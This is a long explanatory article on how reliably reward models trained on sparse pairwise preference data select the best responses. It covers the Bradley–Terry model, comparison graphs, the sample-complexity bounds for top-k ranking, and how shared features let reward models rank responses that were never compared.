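# How reliably reward models pick the best responses when trained on sparse pairwise preferences

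## What is being selected, and from what data?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers train it on many comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, so it learns to give higher scores to the kind of response people pick. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score is the training signal for a language model. Developers also use them to select responses. A language model writes several responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one or few with the highest scores. How often those are really the best depends a good deal on which pairs people compared, and in most datasets they compared very few.

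Suppose a shop wants a two-sentence apology for a customer whose parcel came late. A language model writes eight versions, A to H, and the reward model must return the best one, or the best two so that an employee can choose between them. In general, the task is to find the k best of N candidates; here N is 8 and k is 1 or 2. A random pick finds the best version one time in eight and the best two one time in 28, because eight responses form 28 pairs.

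### Where developers use this kind of selection

Best-of-N selection means sampling N responses and returning the one that scores highest. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives a large-scale example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the computing power of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to pick among them. Anthropic had not deployed this method in its product at the time. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic trained the scoring model, so this result doesn't show how well selection works with a model trained on preference data. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on 500 software-repair tasks without such selection. According to the trade outlet R&D World, the company reached 82% by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke visible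 tests, and having an internal scoring model pick from the rest.

In 2026, researchers applied the same idea to single steps of an agent, a language model that works through a long task by taking actions. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a second, off-the-shelf language model picks one of several candidate actions at each turn. The coding system in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a verifier built on preference data. To save money, it scores the agent's first action and uses that score to decide whether to generate alternatives.

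Reward models are also used to select training data. *Helios* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the energy sector on the top k candidate answers to each question, as ranked by a reward model. In one experiment in *BEACON* (2025), a reward model scored 16 responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scored became the "chosen" and "rejected" responses in a new training pair. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method with four responses, but a general language model acting as a judge scored them. A bad pick in these pipelines does more harm than a single poor answer shown to a user, because the next model trains on it.

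### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check recent sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. In its basic form, a preference pair records which response was preferred but not how strongly.

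To get from wins to scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the assumption that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference between their scores. Written as a probability:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

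A score gap of 0 gives a win probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, where one unit of score here is about 174 Elo points.

Why should a better response ever lose? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one answer. Each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator then picks whichever total is higher. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the formula above comes out exactly. With a normal distribution in its place one gets a close relative, the Thurstone model. (Whether a single score per response can explain people's choices at all is another matter, since preferences can run in circles.)

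Training turns the formula round. For each pair in the data, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

which is the negative log of the probability that the current scores give to what the person actually did. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is ahead by 2, it is 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, it is 2.13. Each training step raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one, by an amount proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome: 0.5 at a gap of 0, only 0.12 once the chosen response leads by 2. Pairs that the model already orders confidently therefore hardly affect it any more. The scores that make the total loss as small as possible are the maximum likelihood estimate, the scores under which the observed comparisons are most probable. This old and simple loss is still competitive.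 Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs with nothing else, and the 8-billion-parameter version outperformed all earlier open reward models on the seven benchmarks they used.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change how well the scores fit the data. Scores of 7 and 5 fit as well as scores of 107 and 105. This doesn't affect which of the eight apologies is picked, but it matters when someone compares scores across prompts. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for instance, kept a helpfulness prompt only if its best response scored above 6. That rule makes sense for a judge that scores on a fixed scale, but the pairwise loss doesn't ensure that a 6 means the same on every prompt.

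### The comparison graph

In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that someone compared. For a typical preference dataset, this graph consists of tens of thousands of separate pairs, one for each prompt, with no lines between pairs.

A good example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes 40,476 samples, each with a prompt (often a whole conversation) and responses from two different models. Three to five people judged each sample, but they all judged the same two responses, so the extra judgments make each comparison more reliable without adding new comparisons. The dataset is part of the 82,000 pairs used to train the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and of the roughly 109,000 pairs in *RightDiff* (2026). *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a newer dataset of 6,858 comparisons in the same form.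 Each consists of a real user's request, two websites built for it by models whose identities were hidden, and one vote.

Preference data doesn't have to take this shape. *Preference Packing* (2026) notes that almost all open preference datasets consist of pairs, but several have more than one pair per prompt. The counts in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) for a held-out mixture of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer data give an average of 1.8 pairs per prompt. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), most of the 2,243 prompts have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones. Pairing the accepted response with each rejected one gives a small star-shaped graph, with no lines between the rejected responses. Each of the 150,000 examples in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) has three responses that people ranked from best to worst,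 so the graph for each prompt is a full triangle.

The datasets at the far end have almost every entry filled in. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) reports figures for two human-labelled datasets, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does so for PersonalLLM, which AI models labelled.

| Dataset | Prompts | Comparisons | Per prompt | Graph for one prompt |
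|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 40,476 | 1 | two points, one line |
| Chatbot Arena conversations (one comparison kept per prompt) | 32,980 | 32,980 | 1 | two points, one line |
| UltraFeedback and HelpSteer mixture (held-out part) | 12,554 | 22,561 | 1.8 | usually a line or two |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 2,396 | 15 | nearly all 15 pairs of six responses |
| PersonalLLM (training part) | 9,402 | 263,256 | 28 | as many lines as eight responses have pairs |

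For the eight apologies, one would want data like PersonalLLM's, with 28 comparisons per prompt. Such data is probably rare because it is hard to collect that many comparisons from people. PersonalLLM's labels came from machines, and the human-labelled set with 15 comparisons per prompt covers only 160 prompts.

Preference data is sparse when people have compared only a small share of the possible pairs of responses. That share depends on which pairs count as possible. Each HelpSteer3 prompt has two responses and therefore one possible pair, so coverage within a prompt is 100%. Across all 80,952 responses in the dataset, people compared only about one possible pair in 81,000. Most of the missing pairs would compare answers to different prompts, which isn't needed for choosing the best response to a single prompt. For selection, the relevant coverage is over all the responses the language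 model might write to the given prompt, and two responses are a tiny sample of those.

Suppose people compare A with B, C with D, E with F and G with H, and every judgement is correct. We then know the four winners but not which of them is best, because nobody compared responses from different pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D, or of both G and H, would fit the four judgements just as well, since the fit depends only on the difference in scores within each pair.

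### Three goals that are easy to confuse

In this example, the eight apologies, A to H, have true scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2, −0.9 and −1.6. We could want three different things from a reward model.

Estimating the scores means getting the gaps between them right, since the gaps determine the win probabilities. A reward model that gives every apology ten times its true score puts A's chance of beating C above 99.99%, when the true figure is 73%. But it still ranks all eight correctly, which is enough for selection. Sun and colleagues argue that because a reward model in use only has to identify good responses, it need only recover the true reward up to a transformation that preserves the order.

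Most tests measure how well a reward model orders an average pair of responses. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model orders as the labels do, and guessing gives 50%. The labels are noisy. A and B are 0.2 apart, so people prefer A only 55% of the time, and a model with the exact true scores would fail to match 45% of the labels on that pair. In their theory, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, avoid this noise by measuring accuracy against the target score, on two responses drawn independently for the same prompt. It helps to check whether a reported accuracy is measured against labels or the target score.

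The task is to select the top k responses. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the highest-scored candidate is the best one. For larger k, the selection is right if it contains the right k responses, in any order. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures top-1 accuracy on most of its prompts. The reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. A top-k problem is hard mainly when the score gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th responses is small. For the apologies, that gap is 0.2 when k is 1 and 0.8 when k is 2, so selecting the best two is easier than selecting the best one, even though a random guess is less likely to be right.

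Even with eight candidates, a reward model can do well on one of these goals and badly on the other. A model that swaps A and B but ranks the rest correctly orders 27 of the 28 pairs correctly (96%) and returns the wrong apology. A model that puts A first but ranks the other seven in reverse order returns the right apology, even though it orders only 7 pairs correctly (25%).

### Free scores and computed scores

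The Bradley–Terry model is used in two quite different settings, and results from one do not automatically carry over to the other. In the classical setting, every item has its own separate score, estimated from that item's wins and losses. Sports rankings and public leaderboards of language models work this way. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average.

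The same method fails on preference pairs. Sun and colleagues point out that there are typically N/2 comparisons for N responses, well short of the order of N log N needed in theory. A response that wins its only comparison has no finite best score, because the loss keeps falling as its lead grows. A new response, such as any of the eight apologies, has no score at all because it was never in the graph.

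So a reward model computes its scores from the text. In the usual construction, which Liu, Shi and Sun describe, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of the features that the language model extracts from the prompt and response (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and training amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Training then estimates one set of weights shared by all responses instead of a separate number for each response. A comparison between two refund emails changes these weights and therefore the scores of all eight apologies, even though no line in the graph connects the two prompts.

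## How many comparisons are needed to find the top k?

In the classical setting, each response's score is a free parameter, and the response's text doesn't help estimate it. In the smallest case, with two responses, the obvious method is a majority vote.

Say each judge prefers the better response with probability p, and m judges vote independently. The better response's share of the votes has mean p and variance p(1−p)/m, and for large m it roughly follows a normal distribution. The majority is right whenever that share exceeds one half. This happens 95% of the time if p lies 1.645 standard deviations above one half, which gives

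$$m \approx \frac{1.645^2\;p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

This comes to 8 votes at a win probability of 0.75 (an exact calculation gives 9), 65 votes at 0.60, and 268 votes at 0.55. Apologies A and B have scores 0.2 apart, which corresponds to a win probability of 0.55, so it takes about 270 people to settle which is better.

When the score gap Δ is small, the win probability is about 1/2 + Δ/4, and the formula becomes m ≈ 10.8/Δ². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of votes needed, whereas 99% certainty takes only twice as many votes as 95%, and 99.9% takes 3.5 times as many as 95%.

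### The bound for N responses

With N responses, the theory usually assumes a random design. Someone picks each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs with probability q, independently of everything else, and collects L judgements on every pair picked. That makes about m = N²qL/2 comparisons in total and NqL per response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the number of comparisons needed to find exactly the right top k is of the order of

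$$\frac{N\log N}{\Delta^2}$$

with the natural logarithm and Δ the gap between the k-th and the (k+1)-th response.

Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, proved that fewer will not do. Take any method at all. If

$$L \le c\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log N-2}{N q\,\Delta^2}$$

for a certain constant c, then some set of scores with gap Δ exists on which the method returns the wrong top k with probability at least ε. This is a worst-case bound. Other scores with the same gap may be easier.

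Chen and Suh also gave a two-stage method that needs no more than this order of comparisons. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) then showed that two standard methods, the spectral method and regularized MLE, each achieve this on their own. Both find the right set, with a failure probability of order 1/N⁵ at most, when q is at least a constant times log N/N and m is at least a constant times N log N/Δ². *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) already had a similar result for the spectral method, but only for q of order √(log N/N) or more. Ignoring constants, at N = 100 that means comparing 21% of all pairs, while log N/N means comparing under 5%.

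The definition of the gap matters here. These papers work with strengths, w = e^score, and define

$$\Delta = \frac{w_k-w_{k+1}}{w_{\max}}$$

For the eight apologies this is 0.18 when k = 1 and 0.45 when k = 2, where the plain score gaps are 0.2 and 0.8. All three papers also hold the range of scores fixed, so w_max/w_min may not grow with N in their main results. (Otherwise the two kinds of gap could drift apart without limit.)

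There is also a statistical reason for the fixed range. A comparison between very unequal responses provides little information because its outcome is nearly certain. In *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021) measure the information in one comparison as p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This value shrinks exponentially as the two scores move apart. It is 0.25 for A against B, but only 0.026 for A against H. If the range is wide enough, most random pairs are too unequal to provide much information.

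Chen, Fan and colleagues extended their guarantees to wider ranges, but the required number of comparisons then grows with the square of w_max/w_min for the spectral method and with its fourth power for penalised maximum likelihood. For the apologies that ratio is 37, so the factors are about 1,300 and 1.8 million. The lower bound doesn't grow with this ratio, so the upper and lower bounds no longer match when the range is wide. Chen, Fan and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to Δ, which doesn't capture the difficulty of the problem well in that case, and they leave open how the required number truly depends on the ratio.

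The 1/Δ² in the formula is the same as in the majority vote. The factor N appears because every response needs its own comparisons, and the factor log N because more responses create more chances for error. Among 100 responses, many mediocre ones could do well by luck, so to keep the total risk near 5%, each of them may have a risk of only about 0.05%. In the majority-vote formula, going from 5% to 0.05% replaces 1.645 with 3.29, which quadruples the number of votes needed. The tails of the normal distribution fall off so fast that reducing the risk to 1/N takes only a number of votes proportional to log N.

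### Responses that nobody compares

The condition on q is separate, and repeating judgements on the same pairs doesn't help meet it. Suppose N = 100 and q = 0.02. The probability that a given response is never compared with any of the other 99 is 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. On average, 13 or 14 of the 100 responses are never compared, so no method can rank them. The best response has the same 13.5% chance of being left out, in which case no number of judgements on the other pairs will identify it. The chance that at least one of the top ten is left out is about 77%.

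The average number of isolated responses falls sharply as q rises. It is one at q = log N/N, here 4.6%, and 0.007 at twice that. Chen, Fan and colleagues note that if q is even slightly below log N/N, the comparison graph is disconnected with high probability as N grows.

At q = 0.02 the design has 99 pairs on average, and 99 well-chosen pairs would be enough to connect all 100 responses. Responses end up isolated because the pairs are chosen at random. A better choice of pairs wouldn't remove the main bound, though, because Jang and colleagues proved that N log N/Δ² comparisons are necessary in the worst case for any given comparison graph. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proves guarantees for both standard methods on arbitrary fixed graphs. These guarantees depend on how well connected the graph is and include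 some extra logarithmic factors.

### Two ways to turn wins into scores

*Rank Centrality* (2012) proposed the spectral method, also called Rank Centrality, which uses a random walk over the responses.

1. Choose a number d at least as large as the largest number of opponents that any response has.
2. From the current response, pick each of its opponents with probability 1/d, and otherwise stay put.
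3. Move to the picked opponent with a probability equal to the share of their mutual comparisons that the opponent won. If the move fails, stay.
4. Compute the share of time that the walk spends at each response in the long run.
5. Return the k responses with the largest shares.

The walk tends to move towards responses that beat their neighbours, and a win over a strong response counts for more because the walk visits strong responses more often. With exact win probabilities, the share of time the walk spends at each response is proportional to that response's strength. With only A and B, the walk moves from B to A at a rate of 0.55 and back at a rate of 0.45, so it spends 55% of its time at A and 45% at B. The ratio is 1.22, and its logarithm is the true gap of 0.2. On a larger graph the same balance holds along every line, so indirect comparisons also count. For example, C's wins over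 D help to estimate A's strength if A has been compared with C.

Maximum likelihood uses the loss from reward-model training, but with a free score for each response. Chen, Fan and colleagues add a penalty to it:

$$\sum_{\text{compared pairs}}\text{(average loss on the pair)}\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$$

The fitting procedure starts with all scores at zero and calculates each response's expected number of wins under the current scores. It then raises the scores of responses that won more than expected, lowers the others, shrinks all scores slightly towards zero because of the penalty, and repeats. The function has a single minimum, so the starting point doesn't matter. Without the penalty, the procedure stops where every response's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

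The penalty keeps all scores finite, which maximum likelihood alone may not do. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe Ford's 1957 result that finite maximum likelihood scores exist only if, for every split of the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. A single unbeaten response violates this condition. The random walk also has trouble with an unbeaten response because it can never leave one. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020) proved in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* that the penalty is unnecessary when there are enough random comparisons and the scores lie in a bounded range.

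Chen, Fan and colleagues ran simulations with 200 items and found that the spectral method and maximum likelihood performed almost identically. Chen, Gao and Zhang explain why. The items in the test of top-k accuracy had only two strengths, one for the top k and one for the rest. When the gap between those strengths is small, the two methods have the same effective variance. In every other case, the spectral method's variance is larger. In their own simulations, also with 200 items but with scores spread over several levels or drawn at random, maximum likelihood always did better, often by a wide margin. Both methods need the same order of comparisons, but the spectral method has a worse constant factor. I see no reason to prefer it for a few dozen candidates, where computing time hardly matters.

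### Why the largest error matters more than the average

Most early guarantees for these methods concerned the average error of the scores, but a small average error is not enough to find the top k. Suppose there are 100 responses, with a gap of 0.5 between the true scores of the kth and (k+1)th best. If every estimated score is off by 0.2, some too high and some too low, the selection is still right, because two errors of 0.2 cannot close a gap of 0.5. If instead 99 estimates are perfect and one mediocre response is scored 2 too high, the root-mean-square error is also 0.2, but that response may well be placed in the top k.

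A bound on the largest error rules this out. If every estimate is within e of the true score, the estimate for a response in the true top k is at most e too low, and the estimate for a response outside it is at most e too high. The estimates therefore pick the correct top k whenever the true scores on either side of the cutoff differ by more than 2e. For the apologies, errors below 0.1 guarantee finding the best one, and errors below 0.4 guarantee finding the best two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a very wrong score for H does no harm as long as H stays near the bottom.

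Chen, Fan and colleagues' main result is that, for both methods, the largest error relative to the largest strength is at most of order √(log N/(NqL)). The errors are therefore spread fairly evenly, with no single response's score far off. To prove this, they drop all the comparisons involving one response and recompute the scores from the rest. The new scores hardly differ from the old ones and don't depend on the dropped comparisons, so standard probability bounds limit how far those comparisons can shift that response's score. Setting the error bound below half the gap and solving for the number of comparisons gives N log N/Δ² again.

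### Asking for more, or for less

A complete ranking needs far more comparisons than a top k. Chen and Suh point out that the N−1 normalised gaps between neighbours add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(N−1). Substituting this into the bound gives at least order N³ log N comparisons, whatever the scores are.

In the other direction, someone who wants a shortlist may not mind a few wrong entries. Chen, Gao and Zhang worked out what this saves. They use the plain score gap Δ, and their results depend on a signal-to-noise ratio

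$$\text{SNR}=\frac{NqL\,\Delta^2}{V}$$

which is the number of comparisons per response times the squared gap, divided by an effective variance V. V is 4 when all scores are close together and grows with their range. If k is a fixed share of N, say a quarter, the share of wrong entries falls roughly like exp(−SNR/8). Doubling the comparisons thus squares the share: if some amount of data leaves 10% of the list wrong, twice as much leaves about 1%.

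For a short list, the saving mostly disappears. With k = 5, the SNR has to exceed about 2 log N before the share of mistakes goes to zero, while for the top quarter any SNR that keeps growing is enough. The difference comes from how many responses lie outside the top k relative to k. Suppose one in a thousand of them gets a score that is much too high. Among 10,000 responses, that makes about ten when k = 5, enough to fill the list twice, but only seven or eight when k = 2,500, which is about 0.3% of the list.

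For a list with no mistakes at all, they found the exact threshold for large N:

$$\text{SNR} > 2\left(\sqrt{\log k}+\sqrt{\log (N-k)}\right)^2$$

Maximum likelihood succeeds above this threshold, and below it every method fails in the worst case. With N = 200, the right-hand side is 10.6 for k = 1 and 35.6 for k = 50. At the same gap, identifying the top 50 exactly therefore takes more than three times as much data as identifying the single best response, because more good responses could be wrongly left out.

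### Simply counting wins

All of this relies on the Bradley–Terry model. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) drops that model and allows any pairwise win probabilities, even ones that make preferences cyclic. It defines a response's quality as its probability of beating a response drawn at random from all N. Its method counts each response's wins and keeps the k responses with the most.

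In their design each pair gets r chances of a comparison, each of which happens with probability q. They proved that counting finds the right top k, with a failure probability of at most 1/N¹⁴, if the gap in average win probability is at least

$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{Nqr}}$$

With 1/7 in place of the 8, every method fails at least one time in seven in the worst case, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor could be large. The two constants differ by a factor of 56, and the number of comparisons scales with the square of the constant, so the gap in comparisons is a factor of about 3,100.

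Their result for approximate lists allows h of the k entries to be wrong and uses the gap between the (k−h)-th and (k+h+1)-th responses. With evenly spaced responses, allowing one mistake triples the gap and cuts the required comparisons to a ninth.

However, counting wins ignores who the opponents were, so it works only if all responses face a similar mix. Suppose people compare A only with B and E only with H, 100 times each. A can expect 55 wins and E 87, so counting would probably rank E above A even though A is better, and more repetitions would make this error more likely. Chen, Fan and colleagues regard few pairs with many repetitions as the hardest situation, and note that Shah and Wainwright's design doesn't come close to it. When every pair is compared equally often, counting and unpenalised maximum likelihood give the same order, because maximum likelihood matches each response's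 expected wins to its actual wins, and expected wins rise with the score.

In simulations with 500 items and every pair compared, Shah and Wainwright tested counting against Chen and Suh's two-stage method. Both found the top 125 every time under the Bradley–Terry model. When one added item always beat the top quarter and lost to the rest, counting still succeeded but the two-stage method failed. These conditions favoured counting, because every pair was compared and, in that test, the number of repetitions came from a theorem about counting.

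Their tests on real data are closer to the problem of choosing among a few candidates. Crowd workers compared 16 distances between cities, 10 piano notes and 8 paragraphs with spelling mistakes. Each set had between 184 and 408 comparisons, and 17% to 40% of the answers were wrong. Counting recovered the top quarter with fewer errors than the two-stage method on all three sets. This is decent evidence that a crude method can work about as well as a more complex one at this size, though three small datasets aren't enough to show which method is best.

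### What this means for 4 to 64 candidates

Most of these theorems describe what happens as N grows, and nobody has tried to make their constants small. Some give no information for a handful of candidates. Chen and Suh's lower bound contains the expression (1−ε) log N − 2, which is negative for N = 8 and ε = 5%, so it rules out nothing. Shah and Wainwright's guarantee does apply to eight candidates, but it is very conservative. A version with a failure probability of at most 1/N², or 1.6% here, requires about 131,000 comparisons to find the best apology, while a normal approximation gives about 5,400 for the same reliability.

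With so few candidates one can do the calculation directly. Suppose the best response leads by a score gap of 0.2, all the others are tied, people compare every pair equally often, and the response with the most wins gets picked. For this to be right 95% of the time, the normal approximation gives:

| Candidates | Possible pairs | Comparisons needed | N log N / gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,300 | 139 |
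| 8 | 28 | 3,800 | 416 |
| 16 | 120 | 9,900 | 1,109 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 55,000 | 6,654 |

The large-N formula gets the growth right even here, because the ratio between the last two columns stays between 8 and 9.5. But neither the formula nor the exact threshold of Chen, Gao and Zhang gives that factor. For k = 1 and scores close together, their threshold gives a factor of about 4, which is correct in the large-N limit but only about half the factor needed for 64 candidates at 95%.

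The threshold for q matters less at this size because comparing every pair at least once is often feasible. Older theory covers the case where the number of candidates is fixed. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) recall in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that maximum likelihood then converges to the true scores whenever the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on each of its lines keeps growing. A short simulation can estimate how fast it converges for a given N, k and design.

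The gap at the boundary still matters. For the eight apologies with their actual scores, the same approximation gives about 113 comparisons on each of the 28 pairs, or 3,200 in total, to find the best one. Finding the best two takes only about seven per pair, or 200 in total, because the gap there is 0.8 instead of 0.2. If a shortlist of two is enough, this reduces the number of comparisons by more than 90%.

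Nobody knows the gap before collecting the data, so these figures help more with judging a plan than with fixing the number of comparisons in advance. One can also adjust that number as results come in. A tiny gap is also less of a problem than it looks from these figures. If the shop sends apology B instead of A, it has made a mistake by the standard of exact recovery, but 45% of people would have preferred B.

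Even so, collecting 3,200 judgements for a single prompt is infeasible. At that rate, all 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference would be enough to pick the best of eight responses for about a dozen prompts.

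## How can a reward model rank responses that were never compared?

Unlike scores fitted independently for each response, a reward model can rank two responses that no chain of comparisons connects, because it computes scores from features that responses to different prompts share. It can do this if the comparisons, on any prompts, show how people value the features in which the two responses differ.

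Suppose a reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of two features, whether it explains what went wrong and whether it offers compensation. The training pairs are about late flights and broken kettles. When two responses differ only in the explanation, people prefer the one that has it 60% of the time, so the explanation's weight is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. When they differ only in compensation, people prefer the one that offers it 73% of the time, so that weight is 1. An apology for the late parcel then scores 1.41 with both features, 1 with only compensation, 0.41 with only an explanation and 0 with neither, even though nobody has compared apologies for that parcel. The model also predicts that people will prefer compensation alone to an explanation alone 64% of the time, a comparison that no training pair contained.

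This can fail in two ways. People may value compensation differently after a late parcel than after a late flight, in which case more comparisons about flights won't help the model rank responses about parcels. Or the two responses in each training pair may always offer the same compensation, so the model can't learn from the data how much weight to give it.

### The linear case

In general, such a weighted sum has the form r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ lists the d features and θ their weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the error of the maximum likelihood estimate of θ. Write z for the difference between the feature lists of the two responses in a pair. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, then with probability at least 1−δ, and leaving out a small regularisation term,

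$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,m}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i z_i^\top$$

where θ* holds the true weights and C is a constant. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the feature differences. Multiplying out the left-hand side shows that it is simply the root-mean-square error of the predicted score gaps over the training pairs. So the bound directly covers only pairs that people compared. For a new pair with feature difference z, one has to multiply it by

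$$\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$$

which is large when the training pairs rarely differ in the way the new pair does. Suppose 90% of the training pairs differ only in the explanation and 10% only in compensation. The multiplier is then 1.05 for a new pair that differs in the explanation and 3.2 for one that differs in compensation, so it takes nine times as much data to get the second gap equally precise. If no training pair differs in compensation, the multiplier is infinite.

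Giving each response its own free score is a special case, with one feature per response that is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. Zhu and colleagues point out that Σ then becomes the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records which responses were compared with each other, and that the bound needs no regularisation as long as the graph is connected. If the graph is in separate pieces, shifting all the scores in one piece by the same amount has size zero under Σ, so the bound does not limit such shifts.

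With shared features, a reward model estimates d weights instead of a separate score for each response. The 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference provide half a comparison per separate score, but about ten per weight for a model with 4,096 features.

The other quantity in the bound is

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}$$

where L caps the length of the feature vector and B that of the weight vector, so no score can exceed LB in size. This γ is the familiar p(1−p), the information in one comparison, at a gap of LB. The number of comparisons needed grows with 1/γ², which is 91 when LB is 2, about 3,200 when it is 4, and 8.9 million when it is 8. The proof treats every comparison as if it were very lopsided, so real data should do much better.

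The bound is useful for identifying what the precision depends on, but it is too loose to serve as a guarantee for an actual model. With 4,096 features, 40,476 pairs, LB = 2 and C set to 1, it allows a typical error of 3 in the gaps, when no gap can be larger than 4.

### Neural reward models

Most reward models are not linear in fixed features. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on the Bradley–Terry model, proved a convergence result for neural networks that compute the score from an embedding, a fixed list of d numbers representing the prompt and response. The formal assumptions, which Sun and colleagues spell out in the longer version, are roughly these:

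- The true score depends only on the embedding, and does so smoothly.
- The network's weights are at most 1 in size and mostly zero, and its depth and width grow with the data at prescribed rates.
- Few of the compared pairs have a win probability near 0 or 1.
- Training ends close to the lowest loss that the network can reach.

The error in the predicted win probabilities (a truncated Kullback–Leibler divergence) is then at most of order

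$$m^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

apart from the network's depth and logarithmic factors. Here β measures how smooth the true score is, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when lopsided pairs are rarer. As m grows, this goes to zero, and over most of the embedding space the predicted score gaps approach the true ones. The network therefore learns the true score up to a constant, even if every response appears in only one comparison. Nothing in the argument requires the two responses in a pair to answer the same prompt.

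If β = 2 and α = 1, halving this quantity takes 11 times as much data with a 10-dimensional embedding. With 4,096 dimensions, the multiplier is a number with 309 digits. Reward models clearly learn faster than that. A likely reason, which Zhu and colleagues mention, is that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a surface of far lower dimension than the embedding.

Dividing an error in the win probability p by p(1−p) gives the resulting error in the score gap. An error of one percentage point changes the gap by 0.04 for two equally good responses, but by 0.39 for A and H, whose scores are 3.6 apart. Sun and colleagues conclude that the compared responses should be fairly close in score.

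### When only the order matters

Picking the best response only requires ranking the candidates correctly, so Sun and colleagues ask whether reward modelling needs the Bradley–Terry model. Their alternative splits each preference pair into two separate examples, with the chosen response labelled 1 and the rejected one labelled 0. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single response, and its log-odds serve as the score.

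Such a classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat whatever opponent it is paired with. This is like counting wins, but it also uses the responses' features. Both methods work if the responses to a prompt face a similar mix of opponents, because a higher true score then always means a higher chance of winning. Apology A would beat a random one of the other seven 82% of the time and B 79% of the time, so a perfect classifier puts A first. The condition is reasonable if the same language model writes all the responses to a prompt.

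Sun and colleagues tested how well both methods pick the best responses, which few studies of this kind do. They used six language models and two sets of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced human judges, and errors were added to its judgments, more often when two responses had similar scores. Each new reward model, a small network on top of fixed embeddings, then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the existing reward model scored the picks.

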